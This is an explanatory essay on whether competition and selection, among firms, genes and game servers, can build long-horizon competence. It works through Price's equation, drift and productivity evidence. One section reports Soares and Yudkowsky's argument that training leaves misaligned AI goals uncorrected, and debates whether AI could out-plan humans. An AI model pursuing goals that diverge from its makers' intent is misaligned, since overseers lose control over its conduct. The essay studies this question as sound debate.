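# Can competition and selection build long-horizon competence when no individual gets clear feedback?

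## How can a population learn what none of its members can?

Long-horizon competence is skill at choices whose results arrive late, rarely, or mixed with the effects of many other causes. Setting a company's direction for the next twenty years requires it, as does preparing a city for a once-a-century flood. People seldom acquire this skill by practice, because few large decisions meet the conditions under which practice works. According to research on human expertise that the essayist Gwern draws on in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, those conditions are many repetitions, quick feedback on objective outcomes, and a stable environment. A population may still come to act well, because members who choose badly fail and disappear while others survive, grow, or are imitated. This process is called selection, and economists have argued since at least 1950 about how much of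 firms' apparent competence it explains.

### One bit of feedback

Gwern illustrates the difficulty with a business whose managers learn nothing about their performance except whether the firm goes bankrupt. Over the years they make thousands of decisions, such as which shop to rent, whom to hire and what to advertise, or billions if one counts their employees' choices. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss, and less when the answer was likely. If 5 per cent of firms fail in a typical year, learning that a firm survived the year provides about 0.07 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.95).

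The managers have to judge everything they did from that small amount of information. If the firm fails, the cause might be a bad accountant, too little spending on research, a new regulation, a war abroad or plain inefficiency, and nobody can rerun the years with one decision changed. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If the firm survives with nine good habits and one bad one, the managers still can't tell which one is bad.

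Suppose there are 1,000 such firms, and half keep a large cash reserve. Each year, 5 per cent of the firms with a reserve fail, against 10 per cent of those without. A firm without a reserve survives nine years in ten, and when it fails, its manager can blame many other things. But after one year, about 475 firms with a reserve remain and about 450 without. If new firms replace the failed ones and copy the habits of survivors picked at random, the ratio of firms with a reserve to firms without grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 every year. The share with a reserve reaches 63 per cent after ten years and 94 per cent after fifty. The firms' other habits roughly average out between the two groups, so nobody has to solve the credit assignment problem.

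With these invented numbers, about 3,100 firms fail during the fifty years, and the population establishes only one habit. Gwern calls this method "horrifically expensive & slow", but thinks there may be no other general method when feedback is this poor.

### Three conditions

Selection happens when a population's make-up changes because members with some traits survive, grow or are imitated more than others. It requires that members differ in a trait (variation), that the difference affects which of them survive or get copied, and that copies, successors or imitators keep, to some degree, the trait that made the original succeed (heredity).

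Heredity is the easiest condition to overlook, and the cash-reserve example shows its effect. Suppose nothing changes except that new firms decide by coin toss whether to keep a reserve. Prudent firms still live longer, so their share rises at first, but it levels off at two thirds. Each new firm starts from nothing, so no progress accumulates beyond the lifetime of individual firms. If existing firms also changed their habits at random every year, the share would stay close to a half, and about 3,750 firms would fail in fifty years, compared with 3,100 when new firms copy survivors. Gwern doubts that real companies copy themselves faithfully enough for selection to improve them much.

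Besides selection, individual learning and deliberate imitation can make a population more competent. In individual learning, a manager sees the result of a decision and changes course, which requires that informative feedback reach that manager. In deliberate imitation, a manager copies a rival that is prospering, which requires visible success but no knowledge of its cause. Selection can work even if every firm keeps its habits unchanged until it closes. In practice the processes mix, and imitation can provide the heredity that selection needs, as when the new firms in the example copy survivors without knowing why those firms survived.

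### Survivors that look rational

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) is the classic statement of the argument as applied to firms. The argument's origins lie partly outside economics. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), an article on Alchian's early career, traces his interest in uncertainty to military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

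Alchian argued that "maximise profit", the textbook assumption about firms, gives a manager no guidance under uncertainty. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, so it makes no sense to ask in advance which one maximises profit. He therefore asked which firms survive, rather than what they intend. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result. A firm also has to do better than its actual competitors, but that can be a low standard, just as a runner can win a race in which everybody loafs.

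In Alchian's best-known illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows this can predict that all the remaining traffic will soon be on that road, although no traveller chose it for a reason. Someone who met only the travellers still moving might take them for wise planners. If the petrol moved to another road, the traffic would move too, without any individual changing direction. He described such cases as the environment "adopting" its survivors rather than individuals "adapting" to it.

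The same reasoning yields predictions about real policies. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he has not altered his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their competitors and a better chance of survival, so a few years later the average firm uses less labour, an effect that a survey of managers would miss.

Alchian also made clear that survival can mislead an observer about skill. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops once both players have won equally often. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left their games to their heirs, about a dozen games would last a thousand years. Similarly, we can infer little about a firm's management from its having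 survived a century unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

Alchian accepted that managers think, and he added imitation and trial and error to the model. He likened imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. But he doubted that trial and error could lead a single firm to the best policy, because the firm would have to be able to tell whether each trial had succeeded, and every step towards the best policy would have to be an improvement. He compared the firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock without ever reaching the top of the mound. In a changing environment, the firm cannot even compare one trial with another, because the conditions of the earlier trial no longer exist.

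In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists may predict markets as if firms maximised profits. He argued that a firm prospers when its behaviour matches what a well-informed maximiser would do and loses resources when it does not, whether that behaviour comes from habit, chance or anything else. He concluded that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximisation (quoted in *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley's 2007 survey of the later theory). Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that active competition would in the long run leave only firms that had come close to the optimum, by skill or by luck.

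Alchian claimed that better firms replace worse ones. Friedman needed the stronger claim that the survivors are close to the best possible, and selection cannot produce a behaviour that no firm has tried. Blume and Easley describe further obstacles. Nelson and Winter showed in 1982 that profit-maximising firms come to dominate if they pay for their growth from retained earnings, but their model held prices fixed and gave every firm the same technology. When prices respond to the mix of firms, a change in the mix can change which firms are more profitable, and Blume and Easley proved in earlier work that inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones.

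The most important result for long-horizon competence comes from Dutta and Radner (1999), who asked whether markets favour firms that maximise expected profit, in the sense of the discounted value of all future dividends. Such a firm caps its reserve by paying out the excess, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A different policy gives the best chance of long survival. Selection favours firms that last, so we cannot assume that the surviving firms are good at anything else. A separate theory covers the parallel question of whether investors with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth.

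### A slow judge over fast learners

Learning from survival alone would take a firm many lifetimes, but people in real firms learn from budgets, forecasts and sales figures within weeks. Gwern combines the two kinds of learning in a model with an outer and an inner level. The outer level is selection through death, bankruptcy or reproductive failure. It is slow and discards most of what it tests, but it measures actual survival. The inner level consists of faster processes, such as a brain, a planning department or a neural network, which learn from richer signals that may be wrong. The outer level removes the systems whose inner learning has gone too far wrong.

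The gain in speed comes from better credit assignment, and it can be measured in game-playing programs. An evolutionary method runs many slightly different programs and builds the next generation using only their final scores. A somewhat finer method assigns credit to individual moves. Gwern quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of a program that plays 100 games of Pong, a simple video tennis game, with about 200 moves in each. If it wins 12, the training procedure marks all 2,400 moves in those games as good and all the moves in the lost games as bad. Many of the marks are wrong, since a lost game may contain excellent returns, but the errors average out over enough games. Karpathy's program needed roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than its computer opponent. Even this crude credit assignment requires only a third to a tenth as much experience as the evolutionary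 method.

Programs that build a model of their environment and plan inside it learn far faster still. One, PILCO, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about ten attempts, while standard methods may struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation for problems much more complex than that. The inner methods are fast when somebody can supply a good model or a good intermediate measure, but for long-range strategy neither is usually available.

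Learning from intermediate measures can lead an agent to pursue them at the expense of the final goal. Gwern cites a 2018 experiment in which Jaderberg and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play a team game of capture the flag. Within each match, an agent learned from points for flags and attacks. An agent that learned only from points might accumulate them but neglect its teammates and lose. So the researchers added an outer level of selection based only on who won. It replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones, altered to change how much internal reward each event in the game brought. Match results gave little information about individual moves, but selecting on them corrected the rewards from which the agents learned those moves.

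Companies have the same structure, with internal figures such as daily users guiding decisions and solvency determining which firms survive. But they lack the conditions that made the experiment work, in which agents played match after match with a definite winner and a computer could copy a good agent exactly. A large retailer such as Sears can take decades to fail, and its successors inherit little. Selection by solvency also acts only on what affects survival, so it can keep a firm's forecasts roughly accurate over decades without improving anything else about the firm.

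### What reality corrects in an AI system

An argument about goals raises a similar question in AI safety. Nate Soares holds that many different training tasks teach an AI system the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so training pulls systems toward general competence from many starting points. He calls this an attractor well. In his view, that competence could serve many different goals, and there is no comparable pull toward the ones the system's makers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When a false belief leads to a wrong prediction, training adjusts whatever produced it. But a goal that fits every training case and diverges from the intended one elsewhere produces no wrong predictions, so training doesn't change it.

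Both rely on human evolution as their main evidence. Natural selection acted on reproductive success and produced humans, with hunger and sexual desire, who later developed contraception and travelled to the Moon. Their abilities reached far beyond the ancestral environment, but their behaviour diverged from what selection had rewarded. This is a single case, and Yudkowsky presents it as the only known one in which such an outer process produced general intelligence.

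Someone who misjudges where a ball will land finds out within a second, but someone who misjudges how rival governments will respond to a twenty-year plan may never find out, or may see a result with so many other causes that it teaches them nothing. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems would gain power by out-planning humans over long horizons, partly because prediction is difficult. If feedback corrects long-range strategy as poorly as it corrects goals, then training need not make a system better at strategy either.

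Soares would answer that skill transfers, since humans reached the Moon without generations of the worst rocket engineers dying off. Yudkowsky likewise expects dangerous abilities to generalise from training tasks that are easy to run, because nobody can run a million failed attempts at the real thing. But the rocket example is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers could test an engine on the ground and watch a rocket explode, and the physics they relied on had passed countless quick experiments. The dispute is over whether strategy against intelligent opponents can be broken into parts that allow such tests. If it can't, selection over a population of AI systems, or of the organisations that run them, remains a possible source of the skill.

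### Strength, speed and reach

Whether a population can learn through selection depends first on the strength of selection, s. This is the difference in growth rate between members with a trait and members without it, per generation unless stated as per year. In the cash reserves example, s is about 0.05 per year. When s is small, chance can hide its effect, especially in a population of a few dozen members, where the luck of two or three moves the average. Weak heredity reduces the effect of selection even when s is large.

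The speed of selection depends on how many generations it needs and how long each one lasts. Fifty years is fast for a religion but too slow for a software company, whose market may be gone by then, along with the conditions that made the trait useful.

Reach concerns how often the decision comes up. If a disaster strikes each of 1,000 firms independently once a century, about ten firms face it every year, so the population has a steady supply of trials. If it strikes all of them together, there is only one trial a century, and between disasters the firms that prepared bear a cost that their rivals avoid. When a decision arises only once, for one actor, there are no other outcomes to select among, and skill at it would have to come from selection on similar decisions.

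## How strong is selection, and how long does it take?

Population geneticists have simple formulas for how advantage, heredity and luck affect the spread of a trait, and these formulas work for firms as well as animals. George Price published the most general one in 1970.

### Price's equation

Take a population of firms and a trait that one can measure, such as how many months of expenses each firm holds in cash. Write z for a firm's value of the trait. Write w for its fitness, which here means the number of firms it accounts for at the end of the period: itself, if it survives, plus any spin-offs and imitators. A bar marks an average over the original firms, and Δ marks a change. Then

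w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is average fitness times the change in the average trait. Cov(w, z) measures selection. It is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when firms with more of the trait leave more successors. E(w Δz) measures transmission. It is the average of fitness times Δz over the original firms, where Δz is the average trait of a firm's successors minus the firm's own trait. Careless copying, forgetting and deliberate revision all affect this term.

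Suppose firm A keeps no reserve, firm B keeps three months of expenses and firm C keeps six, so the average is three. Ten years later A has one successor, B has two and C has three, so average fitness is two. If the successors copy the reserve exactly, the six firms hold 0, 3, 3, 6, 6 and 6 months, and the average has risen by one month to four. The equation gives the same rise. Fitness times reserve is 0, 6 and 18 for the three firms, an average of 8, and subtracting average fitness times average reserve (2 × 3) leaves a covariance of 2. Dividing by the average fitness of two gives one month, and the transmission term adds nothing because the copying is exact.

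Now suppose that C keeps its six months, but its two imitators decide that three months is enough. C's successors then average four months, two fewer than C held, and the transmission term is 3 × (−2) / 3 = −2. This exactly cancels the covariance. C was still the most successful and most imitated firm, but the average reserve stays at three months.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) splits the covariance further, into the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait and the variance of the trait, which are multiplied together. In the example, the slope is a third of a successor per extra month of reserve and the variance is 6, so the covariance is again 2. If all three firms held three months of reserve, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average reserve, however useful reserves were.

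The equation follows from definitions alone, so it is always true and predicts nothing by itself. Some critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone who doesn't yet know the game needs to hear exactly that. For firms, the equation is useful as bookkeeping. Anyone who claims that competition makes firms better has to find a positive covariance between the better trait and growth, and show that poor copying doesn't cancel it.

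It also shows that only relative success counts. Yudkowsky, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), points out that a gene that saved its species from extinction would not become more common as a result, because individuals without it would benefit just as much. Similarly, a bank whose caution prevented a general panic would gain no advantage over its reckless competitors.

### The breeder's equation

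Animal and plant breeders use a shorter formula:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the average trait value of the selected parents, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the average of the whole population. The response R is the change in the population average from one generation to the next. The heritability h², which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of S that reappears in the offspring.

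The breeder's equation can be derived from the Price equation. S is the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* sets out, so it is one month in the three-firm example. Suppose a firm's successors keep a fraction h² of its difference from the old average. The transmission term then equals −(1 − h²) times the covariance of the trait with fitness. Adding the covariance term leaves h² times that covariance, and dividing by average fitness gives R = h²S.

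When heredity is close to zero, even very strong selection barely changes the next generation. Suppose a crisis destroys most firms and the survivors' reserves exceed the old average by five months. If h² is 0.01, the next generation will hold 0.05 months more than the last. If S is only half a month but h² is 0.5, the gain is 0.25 months, five times as large. Frank, in *The Price Equation Program* (2018), similarly divides fitness into a part due to an inherited gene and a part due to the environment, which the next generation does not receive. For example, if a firm prospered because a railway station opened next door, an imitator in another town can't copy that advantage.

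The survivors of the crisis do hold larger reserves for as long as they last. Price called this kind of change subset selection. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) compares it to choosing apples from a fruit stall. Subset selection needs no copying, but it can only pick from variants that already exist.

### From 1 per cent to 99 per cent

If members with a trait grow faster than those without it by s per period, the trait takes about 9.2/s periods to spread from 1 per cent of members to 99 per cent. To see why, let p be the share of members with the trait, so that the odds are p/(1 − p). The odds grow by a factor of e^s each period, so their natural logarithm rises by s. The log-odds are ln(1/99), or about −4.6, at a share of 1 per cent and about +4.6 at 99 per cent, so they must rise by about 9.2.

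With s = 0.02 a year, a habit takes 460 years to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of firms. With s = 0.5 it takes 18 years. In the earlier example of firms with cash reserves, s was about 0.054 a year, which gives 170 years. The share in that example would rise only from 1 to about 5 per cent in the first thirty years, and would reach half after 85 years.

A trait can predict success perfectly and still spread very slowly if the difference in success is small. Yudkowsky imagines self-copying machines that take 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and a variant that takes 999.99999 seconds. The variant always copies itself faster, but it would need more than a billion rounds of copying to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population.

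The 9.2/s rule assumes that no firm loses the trait. Suppose instead that a fraction m of the firms with the trait drop it each year, and that other firms acquire it only by copying. A rare trait can then spread only if s exceeds m, and its share levels off at about 1 − m/s. In the cash-reserve example, if 3 per cent of prudent firms spend their reserve each year, prudence stops spreading at somewhat under half of all firms. If 6 per cent do, prudence dies out, although it still protects every firm that practises it. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern thinks that whole cultures are in roughly this position. Fads, neighbours and new technologies keep altering their practices, and cultures die out so seldom that selection can do little more than remove the errors these changes introduce.

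### Luck in small populations

Drift is change in a population's make-up by chance alone. Suppose half of 50 firms have some trait, and each firm in the next generation copies one of the 50 at random. The share with the trait will typically move by about 7 percentage points, up or down. If s is 0.05 per generation, selection moves the share by a little over one point.

Selection always favors the same type, while runs of luck partly cancel, so selection can prevail given enough time. But drift eventually eliminates one type or the other, within a number of generations comparable to the population size N. Selection needs a number of generations comparable to 1/s, where s is measured per generation because drift acts when new members replace old ones. Selection therefore prevails when 1/s is much smaller than N, or equivalently when N times s is well above 1. With s = 0.02 and a population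 of 1,000, N times s is 20, and selection decides the outcome. With a population of 20, it is 0.4, and the outcome is close to random. In an industry with four large firms, selection would prevail only for a trait with an enormous effect.

New traits can also be lost by chance, since each starts in a single member that may fail for unrelated reasons. Yudkowsky notes that a new beneficial mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, or 6 per cent when the advantage s is 3 per cent. Even a large population therefore loses about 94 of every 100 such improvements. If an improvement arises independently fifty times, the chance that it takes hold at least once is about 95 per cent. Yudkowsky says such a gene needs 768 generations to spread, which matches the log-odds calculation for a single carrier in a population of 100,000.

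Luck also makes selection hard to measure. In the three-firm example, C may have left three successors because of its reserve or because it had a lucky decade. Gardner removes chance from the definition of selection by averaging each member's fitness over everything that might have happened to it. Nobody can observe that average for a real firm, but it can be estimated closely in a large population, because luck averages out across many firms with the same trait.

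### Traits that come along

Selection acts on whole firms, so a trait can become more common merely because it accompanies another that helps. In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to separate the two effects with multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each trait while holding the other measured traits fixed. For two traits with a variance of one and a correlation of ρ, the total selection on the first is

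S₁ = β₁ + ρβ₂

where β₁ and β₂ are the direct effects of the two traits on relative fitness.

Suppose cash reserves and research spending both help firms, with direct effects of 0.2 and 0.1. Cautious founders save a lot and spend little on research, so the correlation between the two is −0.8. Total selection on reserves is then 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12, and total selection on research is 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06. Research spending falls among the survivors even though it helps every firm that does it, so an observer who looked only at the survivors might conclude that research wastes money.

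Lande and Arnold's method would give the correct sign by comparing research spending among firms with similar reserves. But it can correct only for measured traits, and much of what makes a firm good at long-range decisions is hard to measure. That competence could therefore grow or shrink because it accompanies another trait that helps or hurts firms in the market.

### Do firms copy themselves?

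None of this matters much for firms if they pass on too little of their character to their successors, and Yudkowsky thinks that they do. Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off divisions, but much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into a spin-off. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about four generations before the earliest are lost.

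He compares companies with stars. Stars that explode soon after they form are less likely to be in the sky tonight, but new stars don't inherit long lives from old ones. Astronomers therefore shouldn't expect to find intricate machinery inside stars that makes them burn longer. In his view, people design the intricate features of companies, and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information about which designs remain.

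Gwern shares this doubt because if companies reproduced as bacteria do, the descendants of the best company of fifty years ago would have taken over every industry by now. Instead, new divisions often lack whatever made the parent good, acquired companies keep their old character, and large differences in efficiency persist. These facts suggest that the response to selection, R, is small. But R is the product of h² and S, so they don't establish that poor copying is the cause. Differences in efficiency would also persist if efficiency had little effect on which companies survive and grow.

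An older objection concerned purpose. The economist Edith Penrose criticised Alchian's argument in 1952. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* reports her view that such analogies leave out people's conscious decisions, above all the pursuit of profit, and make the growth of large firms look natural and even inevitable. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. *One analogy can hide another* reports that he had added the analogy because readers of a draft thought it would help. Price's equation supports him, since it holds whether a trait comes from a gene, a plan or an accident. But purpose does affect the size of the equation's terms. Managers who redesign their firm every year may improve it, but they also weaken the heredity on which selection relies. Penrose later softened her position and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson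 that she no longer took human deliberation for granted.

Nelson and Winter gave the best-known reply to the problem of copying in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They argued that firms do most things by routine, and that the tendency of routines to persist plays "the same role that genetic inheritance plays" in biology (quoted in *The Inconsistency of Biological Analogies in Economics*, The Market for Ideas).

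Hodgson and Knudsen use this to answer the claim that firms cannot reproduce. Organisms don't copy themselves exactly either. They copy their genes, and an organism's success determines how many copies there are. Similarly, a firm can stay unique while others copy its routines. They define a routine as a capacity that a group keeps even when nobody is using it, as an office keeps its procedures over the weekend. Routines can outlast the people who perform them because newcomers pick up habits from their colleagues. They spread to other firms when employees change jobs, consultants carry them from client to client, rivals imitate them, or a government or an employers' association imposes them.

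Hodgson and Knudsen concede that routines are "much inferior to genes" in how long they last and how accurately they are copied. They also suspect that organisations imitate less well than individuals do, since people have had millions of years to evolve the ability. They say it is an empirical question whether the copying is good enough for selection to work. Nelson also conceded in 1995 that firms are not stuck with their habits the way organisms are stuck with their genes.

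*Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (2006), a post on a blog about the economics of organisations, argues that selection among firms doesn't require a business equivalent of genes, only that firms adjust slowly. If a well-run firm keeps its habits for twenty years while it grows, and a badly run one keeps its habits while it shrinks, better habits govern more of the industry's business even though no firm has copied another. This is subset selection, so improvement stops once the existing habits have been sorted, and the gain is lost when the firms disappear.

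The amount of copying needed depends on what selection has to produce. A simple habit, such as keeping a reserve, can spread even if many firms drop it, as long as selection spreads it faster than they drop it. Yudkowsky's argument is about complex adaptations, in which one improvement has to survive long enough for the next to build on it, and his case is strong for those. Skill at twenty-year strategy is probably closer to a complex adaptation, because it consists of many judgements that have to fit together, and an imitator cannot work them out from a competitor's accounts.

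### Selection among 14,000 game servers

Few researchers have estimated the terms of Price's equation for real institutions, partly because institutions usually last too long. In *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) avoided this problem by studying servers for the video game Minecraft. Each server hosts a community of players, and its administrator governs it by installing plug-ins, small programs that enforce rules automatically. The median community lasted nine weeks, so two years covered about a dozen lifetimes. If 7.5 per cent of firms fail each year, a dozen firm lifetimes would take about a century.

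The researchers queried 370,000 servers every two hours from November 2014 to November 2016. They dropped servers that were offline, lasted less than a month or reported incomplete information, which left about 14,000 (the paper gives both 14,859 and 13,859, and its abstract gives 20,000). They sorted governance plug-ins into four types. Administrative rules strengthen the administrator's control, information rules broadcast announcements to players, communication rules help players talk to one another, and economic rules protect property and allow trade.

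The trait was the share of a community's rules that were of a given type, and fitness was the growth of its membership relative to other communities. For each type, the researchers fitted a straight line to data from 23 points in time, relating the change in the type's reach among players to the variance in its use across communities. The slope estimates the strength of selection, because the covariance between trait and fitness equals a slope times that variance, and the intercept estimates the combined effect of everything else.

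Administrative rules had a slope of 0.117 and an intercept of −3.602, both statistically significant. So communities with more of these rules tended to gain members, while other influences reduced the rules' share. Information rules also had a significant slope, 0.147. For communication and economic rules, neither the slope nor the intercept was significant.

The 9.2/s rule cannot convert these figures into years, because the slope multiplies a variance and is not a difference in growth rates. The two administrative figures also cannot be compared directly, because a share cannot fall by 3.602, so the intercept must be in some other unit. The direction of causation is also unclear, since administrative rules may attract players, or a growing crowd may need more administration, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. They call the intercept "stochastic", but it includes administrators' deliberate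 choices, so it does not measure drift. They also left out some 70,000 servers that failed within a month, when selection may have been harshest.

A second analysis allowed for changing conditions, because a rule that keeps a community going in bad months can look dispensable in an average over all months. The researchers sorted periods into two kinds, according to whether centralised rules (administrative and information) were outgrowing the others, and calculated which mixture of rules would make each type of rule grow fastest in the long run. Administrative rules would grow fastest if they made up the whole mixture, information rules at about 70 per cent of it, economic rules at 42 per cent and communication rules at 15 per cent. The researchers describe the division into two kinds of period as somewhat arbitrary, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the calculation shows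 how selection during one kind of period can remove rules that a community needs in the next.

The study does not help settle the dispute about heredity. Zhong and colleagues could see which rules a new community installed, but not whether its administrator had copied them from a successful server, brought them from an earlier one or chosen them independently.

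## Does competition remove badly run firms?

Competition removes some badly run firms, but others survive for years alongside rivals that produce far more from the same resources. Economists study these differences by measuring productivity, the output a firm gets from a given quantity of inputs. Productivity should be easy for selection to act on, since it affects a firm's costs every day. Selection probably acts more weakly on skill at making long-range decisions.

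### How far apart firms are

Within a typical narrow industry in American manufacturing, a plant that ranks above 90 per cent of its competitors makes 1.92 times as much as one that ranks above only 10 per cent, with the same measured inputs. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the research, reports this figure, which rests on data from 1977. It refers to total factor productivity (TFP). For a plant with output Y, capital K, labour L and materials M,

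TFP = Y / (KᵃLᵇMᶜ)

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If b is 0.3, for example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.3 per cent. Dividing output by all the inputs together accounts for some plants using more machinery than others. Measured by output per worker alone, the gap is about four to one.

TFP is the part of output that measured inputs don't explain, so it reflects workers' skill and data errors as well as good management. *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?* (Fox and Smeets, 2011) adjusted for workers' schooling, experience and pay in eight Danish industries. The adjustment reduced the ratio of TFP between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles from 3.27 to 2.68, so better workers explain part of the gap, but most of it remains.

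The differences also last. According to Syverson, producers typically keep 60 to 80 per cent of their lead or lag from one year to the next. At that rate, a lead would halve in roughly one and a half to three years, which is short compared with the decades that weak selection takes. True leads probably last longer, because random errors in each year's figures make them look shorter than they are.

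Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found wider gaps in poorer countries. They used official data on about 40,000 Indian plants a year, more than 100,000 Chinese firms and more than 160,000 American plants. In the latest year for each country, the ratio was 5.0 in India, 4.9 in China and 3.3 in the United States. India's 5.0 should be compared with this 3.3 rather than with Syverson's much lower American figure of 1.92. One likely reason the two American figures differ is that Hsieh and Klenow measured value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials. If two plants each buy materials for $70 and sell their goods for $100 and $110, their sales differ by 10 per cent but their value added differs by a third.

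Syverson's ratio and Hsieh and Klenow's both measure output by revenue, so they compare plants' revenue productivity, which is physical productivity multiplied by price. In Hsieh and Klenow's model, a technically better plant attracts more capital and labour, expands, and lowers its price until a dollar of inputs earns no more there than elsewhere in the industry. Revenue productivity would then be equal across plants, however much their technical skill differed. If a plant's revenue productivity stays high, some obstacle has kept it too small. The ratios therefore indicate how badly an economy moves resources towards the plants that could use them best.

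Hsieh and Klenow (2009) estimated that total factor productivity in manufacturing would rise by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India if each country allocated capital and labour across plants as efficiently as the United States does. Estimates of this kind are sensitive to the model. Under their main assumption about how readily buyers switch between competing goods, removing all differences in revenue productivity in India would yield a gain of 128 per cent. The estimate rises to 230 per cent if buyers switch more readily, and falls from 128 to 106 per cent if more of the extreme observations are discarded. But data errors could explain the contrast between countries only if they were much larger in China and India than in the United States.

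Klenow (2022), a later summary of the literature, adds that revenue productivity rises strongly with physical productivity, especially in developing economies. In the model, this means that the technically best plants fall furthest short of their proper size. In terms of Price's equation, the variance in productivity is large, but its covariance with growth is smaller than it could be.

### Where productivity growth comes from

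An industry can become more productive because its firms improve, because better firms take business from worse ones, or because new firms replace old ones. To separate these effects, let s be a firm's share of the industry, p its productivity, and P the industry's average productivity in the first year, weighted by share. The change in the average is then

ΔP = Σ sΔp + Σ (p − P)Δs + Σ ΔsΔp + Σ(new) s(p − P) − Σ(closed) s(p − P)

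The first three sums cover firms present in both years. They measure improvement within firms, shifts in share towards firms that were already better than average, and the tendency of improving firms to gain share. The last two measure entry and exit, using new firms' shares from the second year.

Suppose firm A has 50 per cent of an industry and a productivity of 100, B has 30 per cent and a productivity of 80, and C has 20 per cent and a productivity of 60. The average, weighted by share, is 86. Ten years later C has closed, and a new firm with a productivity of 90 has its 20 per cent. A and B have each improved by 4 points, and A has taken 5 per cent of the industry from B. The average is now 96.2. Of the 10.2-point rise, 3.2 points come from improvement within A and B, 1 from the shift of share from B to A, 0.8 from the new firm and 5.2 from C's closure. The third sum, which multiplies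 each firm's change in share by its change in productivity, is zero because A's gain and B's loss cancel. Selection among the original firms therefore accounts for 6.2 points, mostly because C closed.

Syverson reports that Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan concluded in 2001 that reallocation contributes substantially to productivity growth, both among existing plants and through entry and exit. Hsieh and Klenow estimate that better allocation added about 2 per cent a year to Chinese manufacturing productivity between 1998 and 2005, perhaps a third of its growth. Private firms were replacing state-run ones in those years. In India, allocation worsened by about 1.8 per cent a year between 1987 and 1994, although many market reforms began in the late 1980s.

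European evidence suggests that selection among surviving firms is weak. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and their co-authors found that in French and Italian manufacturing, a firm's productivity relative to its competitors is only weakly related to how fast it grows. Reallocation could still have a large total effect if, as in the example, most of that effect comes from firms closing and being replaced.

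A wide spread in productivity can also mean that firms are experimenting. In the American private sector, after a surge of new firms over three years, productivity differences tend to widen and productivity growth tends to slow in the next period. In the period after that, the differences narrow and growth picks up. The pattern is stronger in high-technology industries, where new firms probably try more varied methods before competition selects among them.

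### Selection on profit

Less productive firms close more often. Syverson says this holds almost regardless of country, period or industry. But a firm closes when it loses money, and its profit depends on the prices it can charge as well as on how efficiently it produces.

Suppose two concrete plants each spend $100 on inputs. The first makes 120 units and sells them for 90 cents each, taking in $108. The second makes 100 units but is close to the building sites, so it can charge $1.15 each and takes in $115. If prices fall by a tenth, the first plant's revenue drops to about $97 and the second's to about $104. The more efficient plant now loses money, while the less efficient one still makes a profit.

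In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated the effects of efficiency and demand on firms' survival. Lande and Arnold's regression addresses the same problem in biology. Foster and colleagues studied about a dozen industries with uniform products, where they could observe both quantities and prices. Physically efficient producers tended to charge lower prices. Earlier research had mostly measured revenue productivity, which mixes efficiency with price, so it understated how much efficiency and demand each affect survival. New producers also charged less than established ones, so revenue figures make entrants look less efficient than they are.

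Their result strengthens the case that markets select for technical skill, but it also shows that a skilled firm can fail for lack of demand and a less skilled one can survive on a good location or loyal customers. Demand may matter even more in industries with varied products. In the industries with uniform products, a plant one standard deviation above average produced about 25 per cent more than average from the same inputs. On Hsieh and Klenow's measure, which covers all American manufacturing and includes the quality and variety of products, such a plant produced more than twice the average.

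### An experiment with Indian weavers

Badly run firms might survive because good management costs as much as it brings in. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this among large textile firms in India in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). From 2008 to 2010, they ran a trial with an international consulting company in 28 plants belonging to 17 firms that wove cotton fabric. They chose plants at random to receive free advice on management practices and compared them with a control group.

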